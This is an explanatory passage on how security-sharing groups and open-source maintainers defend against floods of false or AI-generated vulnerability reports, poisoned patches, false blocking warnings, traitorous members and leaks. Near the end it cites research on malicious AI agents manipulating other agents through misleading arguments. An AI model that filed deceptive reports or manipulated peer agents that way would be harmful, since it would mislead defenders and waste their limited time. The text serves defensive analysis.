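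*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45 reports that Anthropic sent curl in November. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs, so fewer were worthless than VulnCheck's partial count suggested. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. An attacker could send such a patch on purpose and hope that a tired maintainer accepts it.

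Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast has a product to sell, so the ratio may be inflated, but even a ratio of 40 would give the sender a large advantage.

Most of the people who sent curl bad reports probably wanted money or credit. An attacker would have other reasons to send them, so ending rewards wouldn't stop it. It could also time a flood of false reports to coincide with a real attack. If a team can check 20 reports a day and receives one real warning among 180 false ones, it has an 11 percent chance of reaching the real one on the first day.

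### Deciding whose reports to read first

Asking reporters whether they had used AI did not help curl much. Stenberg added the question, but people stopped admitting AI use after three or four reports, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Bans also failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

Verified identity makes bans more effective. An ISAC can give each hospital one account after confirming that the hospital exists. But verification will keep away some people with real information, such as an employee who has noticed a break-in and fears being fired. Stenberg has also asked for limits on how many reports an account can send and a minimum account age. A small fee would also discourage floods of reports, but Stenberg decided against one because it would be hard to collect internationally and would put off some people with real findings.

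The team can also use reputation to decide what to read first, starting with reports from people who were right before. Newcomers then have to wait, even if they have found something urgent, and a patient attacker can earn a good reputation. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2021 and gradually became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person released versions containing a hidden way into some Linux computers. Within weeks, a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.

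Another approach is to have senders check their findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This puts the work on the organization that ran the scan, which can also slow down most easily. An attacker won't check its own false reports, but maintainers can require each report to include a small program that triggers the flaw and have a computer run it in isolation. AI has made such programs easy to write, so including one no longer shows that the sender is serious, but maintainers can still reject a report if its program fails.

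Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey that Zorz reports also used AI to vet submissions. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, a category that includes good AI-written code. If the model that vets a change is similar to the one that wrote it, both may miss the same flaws.

### Warnings that cut off legitimate services

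An attacker can also use false warnings to make defenders harm themselves. If an attacker reports the address of a company that processes blood tests as malicious, and 100 hospitals automatically block it, the hospitals stop receiving their test results even though no one has broken into them.

Something like this happened to Tor, a network that helps people browse anonymously, in October 2024. Someone sent suspicious traffic with forged return addresses, so it appeared to come from Tor's servers. Recipients complained to the companies hosting those servers, and a few servers went offline temporarily. The recipients complained in good faith, so verifying their identities would not have prevented the problem.

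Independent confirmation is a better defense here. If the group blocks an address only after three hospitals report it, one mistaken hospital can't cause a block. But the group also becomes less likely to act on a real warning. With 100 independent hospitals that each have a 5 percent chance of noticing an attack, the chance of at least three reports is 88 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for at least one. The group also has to wait for the third report.

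The three reports must be independent. Three hospitals with the same detector may make the same mistake, or all three may be repeating one public list. Ghanem notes that a person's check can also lose its independence if the person reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion. The group can ask each hospital how it noticed the problem, and keep a list of essential services that nobody may block automatically. The list would protect those services from false reports, but it would also give more time to an attacker that takes one over.

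### When some members are lying

Suppose three hospitals have to decide together whether to disconnect a shared records system, and an attacker may control one of them. Hospital A tells hospital B to disconnect. B checks with hospital C, which says that A told it to stay connected. B can't tell whether C is lying about A's message or A sent different messages to B and C.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that no procedure can solve this problem for three parties if messages are unsigned. In general, n parties can agree despite up to f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. Four hospitals can tolerate one traitor, and 100 can tolerate 33. With a fourth hospital, B can compare three versions of A's message and follow the majority. If A is the traitor, the other three can exchange what they received and still reach the same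 decision.

Their result assumes that every party can contact every other directly, that messages arrive within a known time, and that recipients know who sent them. Under those conditions, digital signatures remove the limit because C can no longer misquote A. But if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

The result guarantees that the honest hospitals will agree, not that they will be right. If they all have the same blind spot, they will agree on the wrong answer. The result also takes f, the number of traitors, as given. If 40 of 100 hospitals use the same model and an attacker takes control of it, f jumps from 0 to 40, which is more than the group can tolerate. An attacker can also add fake members. Adding 50 to a group of 100 honest hospitals makes 150 members, one too few to tolerate 50 traitors. The group therefore has to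 verify its members' identities before anyone can rely on the bound.

Most warnings don't require agreement, because each hospital can search its own logs whatever the others decide. The bound matters for joint decisions, such as expelling a member. If the hospitals trust a central body to collect their reports and publish one result, the system can tolerate more liars. Nagaraj and Lee show that the median of many monitors' readings stays within reasonable limits as long as fewer than half are compromised, whereas a single compromised monitor can shift an average by any amount. When all the monitors are honest, using the median makes detection take about 57 percent longer. The median also ignores outliers, one of which may be the only hospital that has noticed a new attack. The central body also becomes an attractive target.

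These results may not fully apply to AI agents that talk to each other in ordinary language. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, considers tolerance of treacherous members a foundation of security, but notes that nobody yet knows the trade-offs between security and performance for freely interacting agents. A message can manipulate such an agent as well as give it false information. In one test by Begin and colleagues, ten agents did better by debating than by betting when up to half of them were malicious, but worse when eight or nine were, because misleading arguments spread faster than the other agents could correct them.

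### Leaks and infiltration

A gang that joins an ISAC, or breaks into a member's email, can learn from the warnings which of its addresses the defenders have found and which of its methods nobody has mentioned yet. Details of an unpatched flaw are even more valuable to the gang.

Microsoft has a program that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. In March 2012, code that used a serious flaw in Windows' remote-access feature to crash computers appeared on a Chinese website within days of Microsoft patching the flaw. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized data from the original private report in the code. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The patch was already out, which limited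 the damage, but the code gave attackers a head start against anyone who hadn't installed it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a particular secret, the chance that it leaks is about 10 percent with ten members and 55 percent with 80. Expelling a member after a leak is too late to protect that secret. Leaks can also be accidental. When curl briefly moved its private reports to GitHub in early 2026, Stenberg found that the system emailed each full report and that the team couldn't turn this off.

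Staged release limits what each member can leak. The organization that knows about a flaw can first tell the few companies that have to write the patch, then give security companies a way to detect attacks, and publish the full details last. In 2025, Microsoft stopped giving example attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. It did this while investigating whether another leak had helped attackers exploit its SharePoint software. Those companies' customers may get protection later, even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

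AI makes partial secrecy less useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, a vague early warning may reveal nearly as much as a detailed one. The curl project has responded by handling minor vulnerabilities in public, so it has fewer secrets to protect and more people can help with repairs. Attackers can read the reports too, so this makes sense only for flaws that would do little damage.

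### Backup channels

An attacker inside a hospital's email system can read the defenders' plans for removing it and send false instructions in the security chief's name. The attacker could also knock the ISAC's server offline just before attacking its members. Defenders therefore need a second way to reach each other, such as a list of phone numbers and a messaging service that doesn't use the hospital's usual logins.

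The second channel has to fail independently of the first. Suppose each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. Both will be down 0.01 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 1 percent of the time if they always fail together because they run on the same cloud service. An attacker can also phone a hospital and pretend to be from the ISAC, so staff should hang up and call back on a number they already have. Somebody has to test those numbers every few months, including at night, and remove those of people who have left.
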